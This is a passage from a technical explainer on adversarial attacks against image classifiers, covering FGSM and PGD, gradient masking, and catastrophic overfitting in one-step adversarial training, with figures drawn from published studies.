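The first term is a steady upward trend and the second is a ripple. The slope is 1 − 2 cos u, which is −1 at the clean image, because the ripple's slope of −2 outweighs the trend's slope of 1. FGSM therefore goes to u = −8, where the loss is 6.0 lower than at the start. The maximum is on the other side, near u = 5.2, with a gain of 7.0. (A drop of 6.0 requires a very high clean loss, but FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the slope, so dividing the whole curve by ten would not change any of their steps.)

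The ripple never changes the loss by more than 2, while the trend changes it by 16 from one side of the box to the other. A much smaller ripple could also reverse the gradient's sign at u = 0. For example, 0.1 sin(20u) never exceeds 0.1 but has the same slope there as 2 sin u. The gradient depends only on how steep the surface is at one point, so a fine ripple can reverse its sign while barely changing the loss. Checking the second derivative at u = 0 would not reveal the problem either, since it is exactly zero there.

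Shorter steps achieve little. A step of 1 raises the loss by 0.68, almost the maximum gain in this direction, and a step of 2 lowers the loss slightly. PGD from the clean image also fails. With steps of 2, it alternates between u = −2 and u = 0. With much smaller steps, it settles on a minor peak near u = −1.05 and never crosses the dip between this peak and the main one. It gains about 0.7, a tenth of the available gain.

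A random start can work much better. If the attack starts at a random u between −8 and 8 and takes one full step, it gains at least 2.0 from about 57% of the starting points. PGD with steps of 2 gains at least 6.0 from about 43% of them, if it keeps the best point it visits. With ten independent starts, PGD has about a 99.7% chance of gaining at least 6.0 at least once, which is a good reason to include random restarts when testing a network.

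But these odds assume that the loss depends on only one pixel value. Suppose instead that u is the average movement of all 3,072 values along a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses. A random start now changes u by only about 0.08, so it almost never gets past the dip, which would take a change of more than 1.05.

A random start can also succeed despite the many dimensions if the ripple exists only very close to the clean image and fades in every direction, because any random move of reasonable length then escapes it. Tramèr and colleagues designed their random start for this situation, and it beat FGSM on networks they had trained against one-step attacks. A gradient from another network can also help if that network has the same trend without the ripple. This gradient sends the attack to u = 8, for a gain of 6.0.

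Both kinds of failure seem to occur in a network that Teymourian and colleagues trained with FGSM at ε = 8/255. They attacked it with FGSM steps of different sizes, including negative ones that go against the gradient's sign. Accuracy dropped sharply at step sizes of 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at 6/255 and −2/255. The 2/255 step worked better than the 6/255 step, which is consistent with overshooting. At a distance of 6/255, however, stepping against the gradient's sign worked better than stepping with it, so the gradient indicated the wrong direction for a step of that size. These accuracies are measured over many images, so a single image need not show both problems.

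### What counts as gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) listed several ways a gradient can be useless: it can be too small, too noisy or point in the wrong direction, or the loss surface can curve much more strongly in some directions than in others. He also noted that masking can be unintentional. In general, gradient masking means that adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead an attack to them.

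The overshoot curve that starts at 0.4 meets this definition, since the network classifies the clean image correctly and the box contains an image it misclassifies. The curve that starts at 3 does not strictly meet it, because the network misclassifies even the clean image.

Masking also depends on the attack. When FGSM overshoots adversarial examples, PGD with short steps can still find them, but a gradient that points in the wrong direction can make both attacks miss. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore treats masking as a matter of degree.

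One sign of masking is that attacks built on another network work better than attacks that use the network's own gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* describes such a case, in which a network was trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked with ε = 0.3. FGSM with the network's own gradient succeeded on 10.1% of the images, but FGSM examples built on a substitute network, trained to imitate the original's answers, succeeded on 38.5%. Against a network trained at ε = 0.3, the same two attacks at that size succeeded on 0.9% and 1.3%. That result rules out only this kind of masking, since a slower attack might still have succeeded.

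### Small, flat and broken gradients

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a small gradient stops it only if the computer rounds those entries to zero. For a two-class model with a margin of 110, the gradient contains a factor of about e⁻¹¹⁰, which is too small for the usual 32-bit format to store. Every sign is then zero and the image does not change. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in networks trained on voting data to this sort of numerical problem and avoids it by changing the attack's loss function. Vanishing gradients that disable the attack are a form of gradient masking unrelated to curvature.

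Networks on which one-step attacks miss often have unusually large gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found an average gradient norm of 0.17 in one such network and 0.10 in an ordinary one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the squared gradient norm rose to about 35 times its earlier value during the collapse.

A network with a flat loss really is robust. If the loss is 0.2 + 0.01t and nothing else in the box affects it, it never exceeds 0.28, so the network always gives the correct class a probability of at least 75%. FGSM finds the worst point exactly, but the network still classifies it correctly. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) observes that successful adversarial training makes the surface more nearly linear. The resulting networks are more robust, yet simple attacks do about as well on them as complex ones. A small FGSM gain could therefore come from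 a flat loss or a curved one, and you need a slower attack to tell which.

Some defenses break the gradient by design. Goodfellow gives the example of a staircase function that rounds each pixel value to a whole brightness step before passing it to an ordinary network. Image files already store whole steps, so the rounding changes neither clean images nor attacks made of whole steps. But the staircase's slope is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient vanishes while the network stays as vulnerable as before.

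Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defense's design. They examined nine defenses from one conference, found that seven relied on it, and broke six of those completely and one partly. For non-differentiable operations like the staircase, they keep the operation in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For defenses that randomize the network or its input, they average the gradient over many random draws. Neither method helps when curvature makes the gradient at the clean image point in the wrong direction for a full step. That gradient is already computed correctly, and averaging repeated computations of it gives the same direction.

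| Case | Is it gradient masking? |
|---|---|
| Overshoot that skips a wrong answer | Yes, against FGSM |
| Misdirection away from a wrong answer | Yes, often against PGD from the clean image too |
| Small gradient with correct signs | No |
| Gradient rounded to zero | Yes, if adversarial examples exist |
| Flat loss throughout the box | No, the network is robust |
| Non-differentiable or randomized defense | Yes, if it only hides adversarial examples |

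Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients beat those with access.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
- A larger limit does not increase an attack's success.

An overshoot alone does not trigger the first sign, because PGD still beats FGSM. It can trigger the last sign if one applies that test to FGSM. Passing all five tests does not prove that the gradients are sound. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) later constructed a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

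### How to read a loss-surface plot

Papers on this subject often show the loss around an image as a three-dimensional surface. Vivek and Babu build theirs from the formula

x* = x + ε₁ · δ₁ + ε₂ · δ₂,

where δ₁ is the sign of the input gradient and δ₂ is a random pattern of pluses and minuses. The numbers ε₁ and ε₂ are the two horizontal coordinates, and the height is the loss at x*. The clean image is at (0, 0) and the FGSM example is at (8, 0).

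If the loss is linear, the surface is a tilted plane that rises toward the FGSM point and is nearly level along the random axis. If the step overshoots, the surface has a ridge between the clean image and the FGSM point and is lower beyond it. If the step is misdirected, the surface falls toward the FGSM point, and the loss may be higher behind the clean image, where ε₁ is negative, or off to one side.

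Only the points on such a plot inside the diamond |ε₁| + |ε₂| ≤ 8 are allowed attacks. At (8, 8), pixel values whose two signs agree have moved by 16, twice the limit, so a peak in the corner of a square plot is not evidence about robustness at ε = 8.

A high loss also does not always mean a wrong label. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) criticizes cross-entropy plots because they do not show where the label changes, and proposes plotting a "decision surface" that does. Kim and colleagues instead color the correctly and incorrectly classified regions differently. Plots of the loss over the weights are no substitute, because *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) found no clear relation between the shape of that surface and a network's robustness.

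### What a slice can hide

A plot of this kind is a two-dimensional slice through 3,072 dimensions and contains only four of the box's 2³⁰⁷² corners. A single point on the FGSM axis with a higher loss than the FGSM example proves that the attack did not find the maximum, but the network may not be robust even if the loss is low across the whole slice.

Random axes are especially likely to miss curvature. Suppose that a surface over 3,072 dimensions bends downward with a curvature of −100 along one direction and is straight along all the others. The average curvature along a random direction is −100/3,072, or about −0.03, which would look straight in a plot. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) show in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* that random slices reflect only this average. They plotted a surface that curves upward in 1,000 directions and downward in 900,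 and the random slice looked like a bowl. They were studying the loss over the weights, but the algebra is the same for pixels. They recommend plotting along the directions of strongest upward and downward curvature instead.

The problem also occurs with images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that most of the curvatures of a trained network's input loss surface are close to zero, so the network behaves almost like a linear classifier in most random directions. The strong curvature lies in a few directions that matter to an attacker.

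Tramèr and colleagues therefore used the signed gradient of another network, made orthogonal to the first axis, as the second axis of their plot. They already knew that perturbations from that network could fool the one they were studying. They also drew the surface at two scales, because the bends that made the gradient misleading were close to the clean image. A plot that is too coarse can hide such bends. For example, the ripple 0.1 sin(20u) repeats about every 0.3 units, so a plot with one point per brightness step cannot show it.

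Averaging over images also removes detail. Huang and colleagues averaged the loss surfaces of the 10% of training images with the largest gradients, and found that during a collapse the loss was highest in the middle of the perturbation box. A peak in the average is good evidence that many images share it, but averaging would blur ridges at different distances into a broad hump and cancel out ripples that differ between images.

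## How training can reward a weak attack

Training against FGSM can create the curvature that makes FGSM fail. Tramèr and colleagues explained in 2017 how this can happen, starting from the fact that the weights being trained also determine the attack.

### Two ways to reach a low training loss

When FGSM stands in for the inner maximum, the trainer solves

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x + δ(θ), y) ], with δ(θ) = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

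The weights θ appear twice here. They set the loss at the attacked image, and they also set which image the attack produces, because FGSM takes its gradient from the same network. In the original min-max problem, the perturbation is always the worst one in the box, so only a robust network gets a low value. Once FGSM replaces the maximum, a sufficiently flexible network can get a low value in two ways:

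- **Robust minimum:** no image in the box has a high loss, so L(θ, x + δ(θ), y) ≈ max L ≈ 0.
- **Degenerate minimum:** the box contains images with a high loss, but FGSM does not produce them, so L(θ, x + δ(θ), y) ≪ max L.

Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero. A network that is robust to strong attacks and a network that only makes FGSM a weak attack can both bring the training loss as close to zero as we like, so both are global minima of the FGSM objective. Only the robust network solves the original problem of minimizing the loss under the worst-case perturbation.

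For example, take two networks and one image, with distances again in units of 1/255 and ε = 8. On the first network, the loss is 0.05 everywhere in the box. On the second, the loss at distance t along the FGSM direction is 0.05 + 2t − t²/4. It rises to 4.05 at t = 4, where the network gives the correct class a probability of less than 2%, and returns to 0.05 at the FGSM corner. Both networks have a training loss of 0.05 on this image, whether the trainer uses only the loss on the FGSM example or averages it with the loss on the clean image, and this would still be true if the second network's peak were ten times as high.

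Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. They also point out that the objective does little to move training out of this minimum, because once FGSM produces only easy images, the loss on those images is close to zero and barely affects the weights. After 6 epochs of FGSM training, their MNIST network misclassified 3.6% of its own FGSM examples but 18.2% of those made on a different network. After 6 more epochs, the figures were 3.8% and 15.5%, so most of the gap remained.

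### An ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks

The main evidence comes from a larger network. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced half of the images in each batch with attacked versions and drew ε at random for each one, up to 16 brightness steps. Their attack was a variant of FGSM called the one-step least-likely-class attack:

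x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL)).

Here y_LL is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The step lowers the loss for this wrong class, which usually raises the loss for the correct one. Like FGSM, the attack uses one gradient at the clean image and ends at a corner of the box.

At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network classified 73.9% of the images correctly under this attack, compared with 77.6% without an attack. The same network with ordinary training classified only 29.5% correctly under attack. But when the attack took many small steps, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 1.5%. Kurakin and colleagues reported this weakness themselves, and also found that multi-step examples made on one network fool other networks less often than one-step examples do. This suggested that the adversarially trained network might still withstand attackers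 who cannot see its weights.

Tramèr and colleagues tested that idea on the same network and on Inception ResNet v2, which they trained in the same way. The models and results date from 2017 or earlier, and the perturbation limit of 16/256 is about twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

### Memorized perturbations and leaked labels

A simpler explanation for the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks is that the network had learned to handle only the perturbations it saw in training. If so, those perturbations should still cause errors in networks that never trained on them.

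One-step perturbations made on adversarially trained models did less harm to other models than those made on ordinary models, as expected if training had reached the degenerate minimum. An ordinarily trained Inception ResNet v2 misclassified 19.6% of clean images. Its error rose to 38.0% on perturbations made on the ordinary Inception v3, but only to 30.8% on those made on the adversarially trained Inception v3. On MNIST, an undefended network's error was 50.7% on perturbations from a second undefended network and 25.4% on perturbations from the second network's FGSM-trained version.

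This comparison is not conclusive on its own. Perturbations tend to transfer best between similar networks, and adversarial training may have made the network less similar to the undefended ones. The same results also include an exception, in which perturbations from the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 caused a 35.9% error rate on the adversarially trained Inception v3, about as much as those from undefended networks. So a perturbation that is weak against the network it came from can still work against another network with the same kind of training.

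Kurakin and colleagues had proposed a different explanation for why networks trained on FGSM examples sometimes classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation may carry information about the label that the network learns to use. They called this effect label leaking, and it disappeared when they used attacks that do not need the correct label.

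An experiment on MNIST gives some support for this. Tramèr and colleagues applied FGSM with ε = 1, which replaces the image with the signed gradient, and their FGSM-trained network still classified 43% of the digits correctly. They had used the network's predicted label instead of the correct one to prevent leaking, but on MNIST the two are nearly always the same.

Label leaking in this sense cannot explain the ImageNet results, since the least-likely-class attack does not use the correct label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones without using the correct label. The attack direction slightly lowered the loss over a range of small step sizes. A bad attack direction can therefore raise accuracy on attacked images above clean accuracy, as a leaked label can.

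### How far the one-step attack fell short

Tramèr and colleagues measured the quality of the one-step attack by comparing its loss on 1,000 random test images with the loss from an iterated attack, which they used as a proxy for the true maximum loss.

| Measurement on Inception v3 | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One-step loss as a share of the iterated attack's loss | 19% | 7% |
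| Cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average norm of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

In the first result, Tramèr and colleagues write that the one-step attack gets "within 19%" of the optimum loss on the ordinary network, which must mean that it reaches 19% of the best known loss. If it meant that the attack falls 19% short, the drop to 7% would show that training had improved the attack, the opposite of what they conclude. The same ratio is given for several MNIST networks in their appendix, and the highest value, 49%, belongs to a network they describe as very close to linear, where a one-step attack should work best. On Inception ResNet v2, the ratio fell from 17% to 8%.

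The ordinary network's ratio is only 19%, even though the attack makes that network misclassify 69.6% of images. One reason is that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an iterated attack can keep raising the loss long after the label has changed. Another is that the least-likely-class attack does not directly maximize the loss for the correct class. The level of the ratio is therefore weak evidence of how linear the surface is, and the drop after training is more informative.

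The cosine measures how similar the two attacks' directions are. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. An Inception v3 image has about 268,000 pixel values, so two random patterns of pluses and minuses typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. At 0.02, the one-step and multi-step directions were still more aligned than expected by chance, but much less aligned than before training.

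The larger gradient and the iterated attack, which still succeeded on nearly every image, rule out the explanation that the loss had become flat around the images. Tramèr and colleagues also considered whether training had shrunk the gradients until they became numerically unreliable, as some other defenses do. The ImageNet gradients had grown, however, and on MNIST the average gradient norm barely changed, from 0.12 to 0.11.

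On MNIST, the drop in the ratio depended on the architecture. For two convolutional networks, the ratio fell from 17% and 25% to 0%. For the nearly linear network, which had only fully connected layers, it fell from 49% to 16%, perhaps because such a network is less able to bend its loss surface. For a third convolutional network, it fell from 25% to 8% with input dropout, which blanks a random part of each image during training, and from 23% to 1% without it. Input dropout probably helped by varying the perturbations, though it did little for the other architectures.

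### Attacks that still worked

The next table gives the top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested the attacks on 10,000 test images at ε = 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step after a random step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
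| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

On the trained network, the one-step attack added less than five percentage points to the clean error. Kurakin and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed with step size, at 73.5%, 74.0%, 74.5% and 73.9% for steps of 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the gradient at the clean image had pointed toward higher losses across the box, accuracy should have fallen as the step grew.

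The transferred attack uses the gradient of Inception v4, an undefended network, and does not use the trained network's weights. It caused errors on 36.3% of examples, compared with 26.6% for the attack using the trained network's own gradient. The box therefore contained adversarial examples that a single straight step could reach, but the network's own gradient did not point toward them. On the ordinary network, the transferred attack caused fewer errors than the network's own gradient did, 43.8% against 69.6%.

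This reversal is the sign of gradient masking described earlier, since an attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who does not when both use the same kind of attack. A transferred attack can also fail because the two networks are too different, so its failure does not rule out gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues recommend including transferred examples in every evaluation of a defense.

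The random step gives more detail about where the problem lies. In symbols, the random-start attack described earlier, which Tramèr and colleagues call R+FGSM when they combine it with FGSM, is

x′ = x + α · sign(z), where z is random Gaussian noise,

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y)).

The attack computes only one gradient, but at x′ instead of at the clean image. In the ImageNet experiment, which used the least-likely-class version, α was half of ε, so about half of the pixel values moved by 8/256 and then back, while the rest moved by the full 16/256. This wastes much of the allowed change, yet the error rose from 26.6% to 64.8%.

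The randomized attack took its gradient from a different point and made the gradient step half as long, so either change could explain the improvement. If the original attack had merely overshot, the shorter step alone would have helped. But Tramèr and colleagues found that FGSM with a step of ε − α was weaker than FGSM with the full ε on all the networks they tested, so the improvement came mostly from the better gradient. The slopes close to the clean image were misleading, and a random step was enough to escape that region despite the huge number of dimensions, which matches the case of a ripple that fades in every direction.

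The random step also strengthened the attack on the ordinary network, from 69.6% to 80.0%. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that loss surfaces are generally less smooth near the data. But on some of their MNIST networks, the random step made no difference or slightly weakened the attack, so this is probably not a general rule.

The two-step attack takes its first step along the network's own gradient and then computes a new gradient. On the ordinary Inception v3, this first step worked better than a random one, with 86.3% error against 80.0%. On the trained network, it worked worse, with 58.3% against 64.8%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the trained network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This holds for that network but not for Inception ResNet v2, where the two-step attack caused 41.6% error and the random step 37.5%. In both networks,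 the gradient a short distance from the clean image was much more useful than the gradient at the image itself.

Tramèr and colleagues' loss-surface plots for this network show individual images, so they illustrate the mechanism but not how common it is. A separate experiment on 500 correctly classified images gives a better idea of its frequency. For each image, the researchers looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that were partly aligned with the gradient and changed the label. With perturbations limited to 10 brightness steps or more, they found none for about 80% of the images on the trained network, and more than 90 for most of the rest. The gradient was apparently useless for attacking most images, though quite informative for a minority.

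### Ensemble adversarial training

If the problem is that the weights control the attack, one remedy is to take part of the attack from elsewhere. Ensemble adversarial training uses perturbations from other networks, whose weights stay fixed:

1. Train several ordinary networks and freeze them.
2. For each batch, choose either the current network or one of the frozen networks as the source of the gradient.
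3. Use that gradient to make one-step adversarial examples and replace half of the batch with them.
4. Update the current network's weights on the mixed batch.

Changing the current weights cannot weaken the frozen networks' perturbations, so the network being trained has to classify the perturbed inputs correctly to get a low loss on them. The trainer can also compute the frozen networks' gradients in advance, which reduces the computation per batch. But training took longer to converge, with Inception v3 needing about 280 epochs, compared with 187 for the earlier adversarially trained version.

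| Inception v3 | Clean error | Own one-step attack | Worst case over transferred attacks | One-step share of iterated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 19% |
| One-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 7% |
| Ensemble with two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 13% |
| Ensemble with three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 18% |

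With three frozen networks, the ratio almost returned to its value for the ordinary network. On Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training raised the ratio from 8% to 14%, compared with 17% for the ordinary network. The two-step attack also beat the random step again, which is further evidence that the gradients had become informative.

But informative gradients do not make a network robust. The ordinary network has the highest ratio in the table and is also the easiest to attack. Ensemble training raised the error under the network's own one-step attack from 26.6% to 43.3%, partly because the network was trained on fewer of its own perturbations. When the attacker knew the weights, the ensemble-trained networks did about as badly as the earlier version against iterated attacks and attacks with a random step. They did better against transferred attacks, but later work reduced that advantage.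 In an April 2020 update, Tramèr and colleagues report that a stronger transferred attack cut the accuracy of their best ImageNet network to 22%, and that multi-step adversarial training had by then been applied to ImageNet and superseded their method.

A multi-step attack such as PGD is harder to weaken because it recomputes the gradient as it moves. In principle, the argument about degenerate minima still applies, since PGD also depends on the current weights and does not always find the maximum loss. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) claim in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* that PGD training does reach such a minimum. They trained an MNIST network with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3, and attacked it with a method that averages gradients over random points around the image. When the attacks were instead limited to perturbations of Euclidean length 4.0,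 accuracy was 92.8% under ordinary PGD and 0.0% under their method.

This shows that PGD can badly overestimate robustness, but it is weak evidence for a degenerate minimum of the training objective. A perturbation of Euclidean length 4.0 can change individual pixels by much more than 0.3, which puts it outside the box that the objective covers. Inside the box, the new attack lowered accuracy only from 92.5% to 91.3%. Li and colleagues also did not see similar results on CIFAR-10.

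### Weight updates cannot see the attack react

The existence of a degenerate minimum does not explain how training reaches it. Weakening the attack lowers the training loss, but the gradient does not directly push the weights toward doing so. This is because the FGSM perturbation depends on the weights through a sign function, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined.

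By the chain rule, the full derivative of the FGSM loss with respect to the weights is

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓL, taken at the attacked image.

The first term describes how the loss changes if the attacked image stays where it is. The second describes how the attacked image moves when the weights change, and only this term could steer FGSM toward harmless images. But δ contains only the signs of the gradient's entries, so the second term is zero wherever it is defined. If a small update changes an entry from 0.30 to 0.29, its sign stays positive and the attacked image does not move. If an entry crosses zero, the pixel value jumps by 2ε, and the derivative is undefined at that point.

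Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that training on FGSM examples cannot account for how the attack changes when the weights change. They tried attacks with a usable derivative, such as adding a scaled version of the gradient itself, but training on those examples did not regularize the network nearly as well. They suspected that the examples were too easy.

*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2021) gives a more formal account. In a bi-level problem, the solution of an inner problem (here, the best perturbation) depends on the variables of an outer one (the weights). The paper shows that fast adversarial training is equivalent to a bi-level problem whose inner part is linear along the sign of the input gradient. The solution of that linear problem is again a step with fixed signs, so its derivative with respect to the weights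 is also zero.

*ZeroGrad* (2021) instead treats the derivative of the sign function as infinite where an entry of the input gradient crosses zero, and argues that tiny input gradients can therefore cause very large weight updates. This may usefully describe how abruptly the attack can change, but standard deep-learning software sets this derivative to zero everywhere, so the infinite term never enters the update.

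Training could still reach a degenerate minimum indirectly. An update that lowers the loss more at the FGSM corner than at points on the way there bends the loss surface downward, even though the update is computed with the corner held fixed. Tramèr and colleagues' experiments compare networks before and after training, so they don't show whether this happens gradually or all at once.

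## The sudden loss of linearity during training

The loss of linearity is usually abrupt. A network trained with FGSM can become steadily more robust for a dozen epochs or more and then lose nearly all of its robustness to PGD in about one epoch. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting in 2020 and suspected that it had ruined many earlier attempts at FGSM training.

### A robust network that fails within an epoch

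In Wong and colleagues' experiments, several seemingly unrelated choices made accuracy under PGD suddenly fall to 0% on the training images themselves: starting the FGSM step at the clean image, taking too long a step, or using certain learning-rate schedules or numbers of epochs. The word "overfitting" is therefore a little misleading, because it normally means that a network does well on its training data and badly on new data. Here the network does well against one attack and badly against stronger ones, on training and test images alike. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to the weaker attack.

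The networks were robust before the collapse. When Wong and colleagues stopped plain FGSM training just before it, the network had 38.86% accuracy under the same PGD attack that reduced the fully trained network to 0%. However, its clean accuracy was 71.14%, 14 points lower than the fully trained network's.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and measured it on test images throughout training. The network collapsed around epoch 23.

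| Measurement | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM, so the one-step attacks used in training were nearly as strong as the strongest that PGD could find. FGSM accuracy doubled just as the network lost its robustness, so anyone tracking only that measure would have thought the network had become more robust.

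Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the input gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point in its perturbation box. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradients went from nearly parallel (about 18 degrees apart) to nearly perpendicular (about 87 degrees). The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same time. Before training began, the alignment had been about 0.85, so the network started out fairly linear and FGSM had useful gradients from the first batch.

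### Inside the epoch

Measurements taken once per epoch show an abrupt drop but not what changed first. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and saved the network every 100, 50 or 25 batches, where a batch is the group of images used for one weight update. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. When measured once per epoch, PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. In a run saved every 25 batches, the drop took 75 batches.

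Between two consecutive copies, 100 batches apart, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, and the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same interval. The rise makes sense if FGSM had stopped producing difficult images, because the network would then have been training on effectively clean data, and ordinary training usually gives higher clean accuracy than adversarial training. Someone monitoring only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack would therefore not have noticed the drop in PGD-10 accuracy.

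Pan found an earlier sign in runs measured every 50 batches. The cosine between the two attack directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and only then did PGD-10 accuracy fall. This gradual decline is hard to reconcile with the copies saved every 100 batches, where the cosine was still 0.82 at the last healthy copy and zero at the next. Part of the difference may come from Pan's smoothing of the slower curves, which can spread a sudden drop over more batches. Teymourian and colleagues saw a shorter warning in their own FGSM run, where gradient alignment began to drop at batch 3,775 and the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated around batch 3,825. In both studies, the loss of linearity seems to come before the change in accuracy, by anywhere from 50 to 300 batches.

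Pan also looked for larger fluctuations and slower recovery from them, which often precede abrupt transitions in other systems. Over the 3,000 batches before the collapse, the variance of the cosine rose by a factor of 150 to 280, and successive measurements became more strongly correlated. Some of this may reflect the final decline, which falls inside the same window. These signs were of little use with one measurement per epoch, appearing in only 3 of 11 collapses from published training records. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was no better as a warning, since gaps of 15 points also occurred in healthy runs.

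Pan's single-author study followed only a few runs of one network on one dataset in such detail. Taking extra measurements used up random numbers, which changed which runs collapsed. The exact batch at which events occurred therefore means little, but their general order is more credible because an older experiment showed a similar pattern.

In that experiment, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed an FGSM training run at epoch 12, shortly before it collapsed, and tested the network batch by batch for four more epochs of 196 batches each. The network stayed robust for about 140 batches. Over the next 250, its PGD-10 accuracy fell to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of the full length rose to almost the same level. Short steps were no more harmful than long ones, so the whole FGSM direction had become useless for attacking the network. The 20% step became effective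 again only after batch 392, when PGD-10 accuracy was already zero, and the input gradients grew quickly at the same time.

On this evidence, the failure began with a misdirected step, and the overshoot developed later. If so, plots made some epochs after a network's collapse, where the highest losses lie partway along the FGSM line, show a late stage of the process rather than its cause. Teymourian and colleagues describe a different order. In their plots of the area around one image, the decision boundary started to wrap around the clean and attacked points a few updates before the collapse, and the region between them became misclassified afterwards. A single image may not be typical, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's averages could hide a bend that had already started to form on some images. The order may well vary from image to image.

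### Images with small margins fail first

The 75-batch collapse could have affected all images at once or spread from some to others. To find out which, Pan attacked the same 1,000 held-out images on every saved copy of the model, using the same PGD starting points each time. Pan counted an image as lost from the first of three consecutive copies on which it was vulnerable.

About 16% of the images that had been robust stopped being robust at least 100 batches before the median image did. While the network was still healthy, these images had a median margin of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, before the softmax. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

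This is about what one would expect from any gradual loss of robustness, because images that the network classifies correctly by a small margin are the easiest to attack. It is evidence against a single event that affects every image at once, but it doesn't explain what starts the decline. Pan also reports that tracking the small-margin images separately gave no earlier warning than tracking the average over all images.

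### Tests that miss the collapse

A short PGD attack can miss the collapse as completely as FGSM does. Pan tested the collapsing network with three PGD steps of 2/255 each, and its accuracy under this attack rose to 86% while its accuracy under PGD-10 was falling sharply. A tester who used the three-step attack as a quick check would have concluded that the network was becoming much more robust.

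The gradients along the first few steps were probably misleading too, and a longer attack had more chances to leave the region where this was so. Distance alone is not a good explanation. Three steps of 2/255 cover at most 6/255, so they cannot reach the edge of the box from the clean image, but the box also contained adversarial examples much closer to that image.

Wong and colleagues had proposed a check that takes nearly as little computation. It runs a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch, and training stops if accuracy suddenly drops. This worked on the failures they studied. Detecting a sudden drop from a known level is easier than measuring robustness, but Pan's result suggests that a check with so few steps could fail on other networks.

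Even PGD with 50 steps can overestimate the robustness of a collapsed model. Two collapsed runs of a one-step method that Pan designed had accuracies of about 25% under PGD with 50 steps, but only about 7.5% under AutoAttack. In one of them, PGD-10 accuracy on the 1,000 held-out images was still 59.2% at the end of training. The usual description of collapse, in which PGD accuracy falls to zero, therefore fits plain FGSM training better than it fits some of its successors.

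Pan identifies a collapse in training records when PGD-10 accuracy falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. This criterion allows comparison of published runs, but it misses slower collapses and those that don't show up in held-out PGD accuracy.

### Higher accuracy under attack than without one

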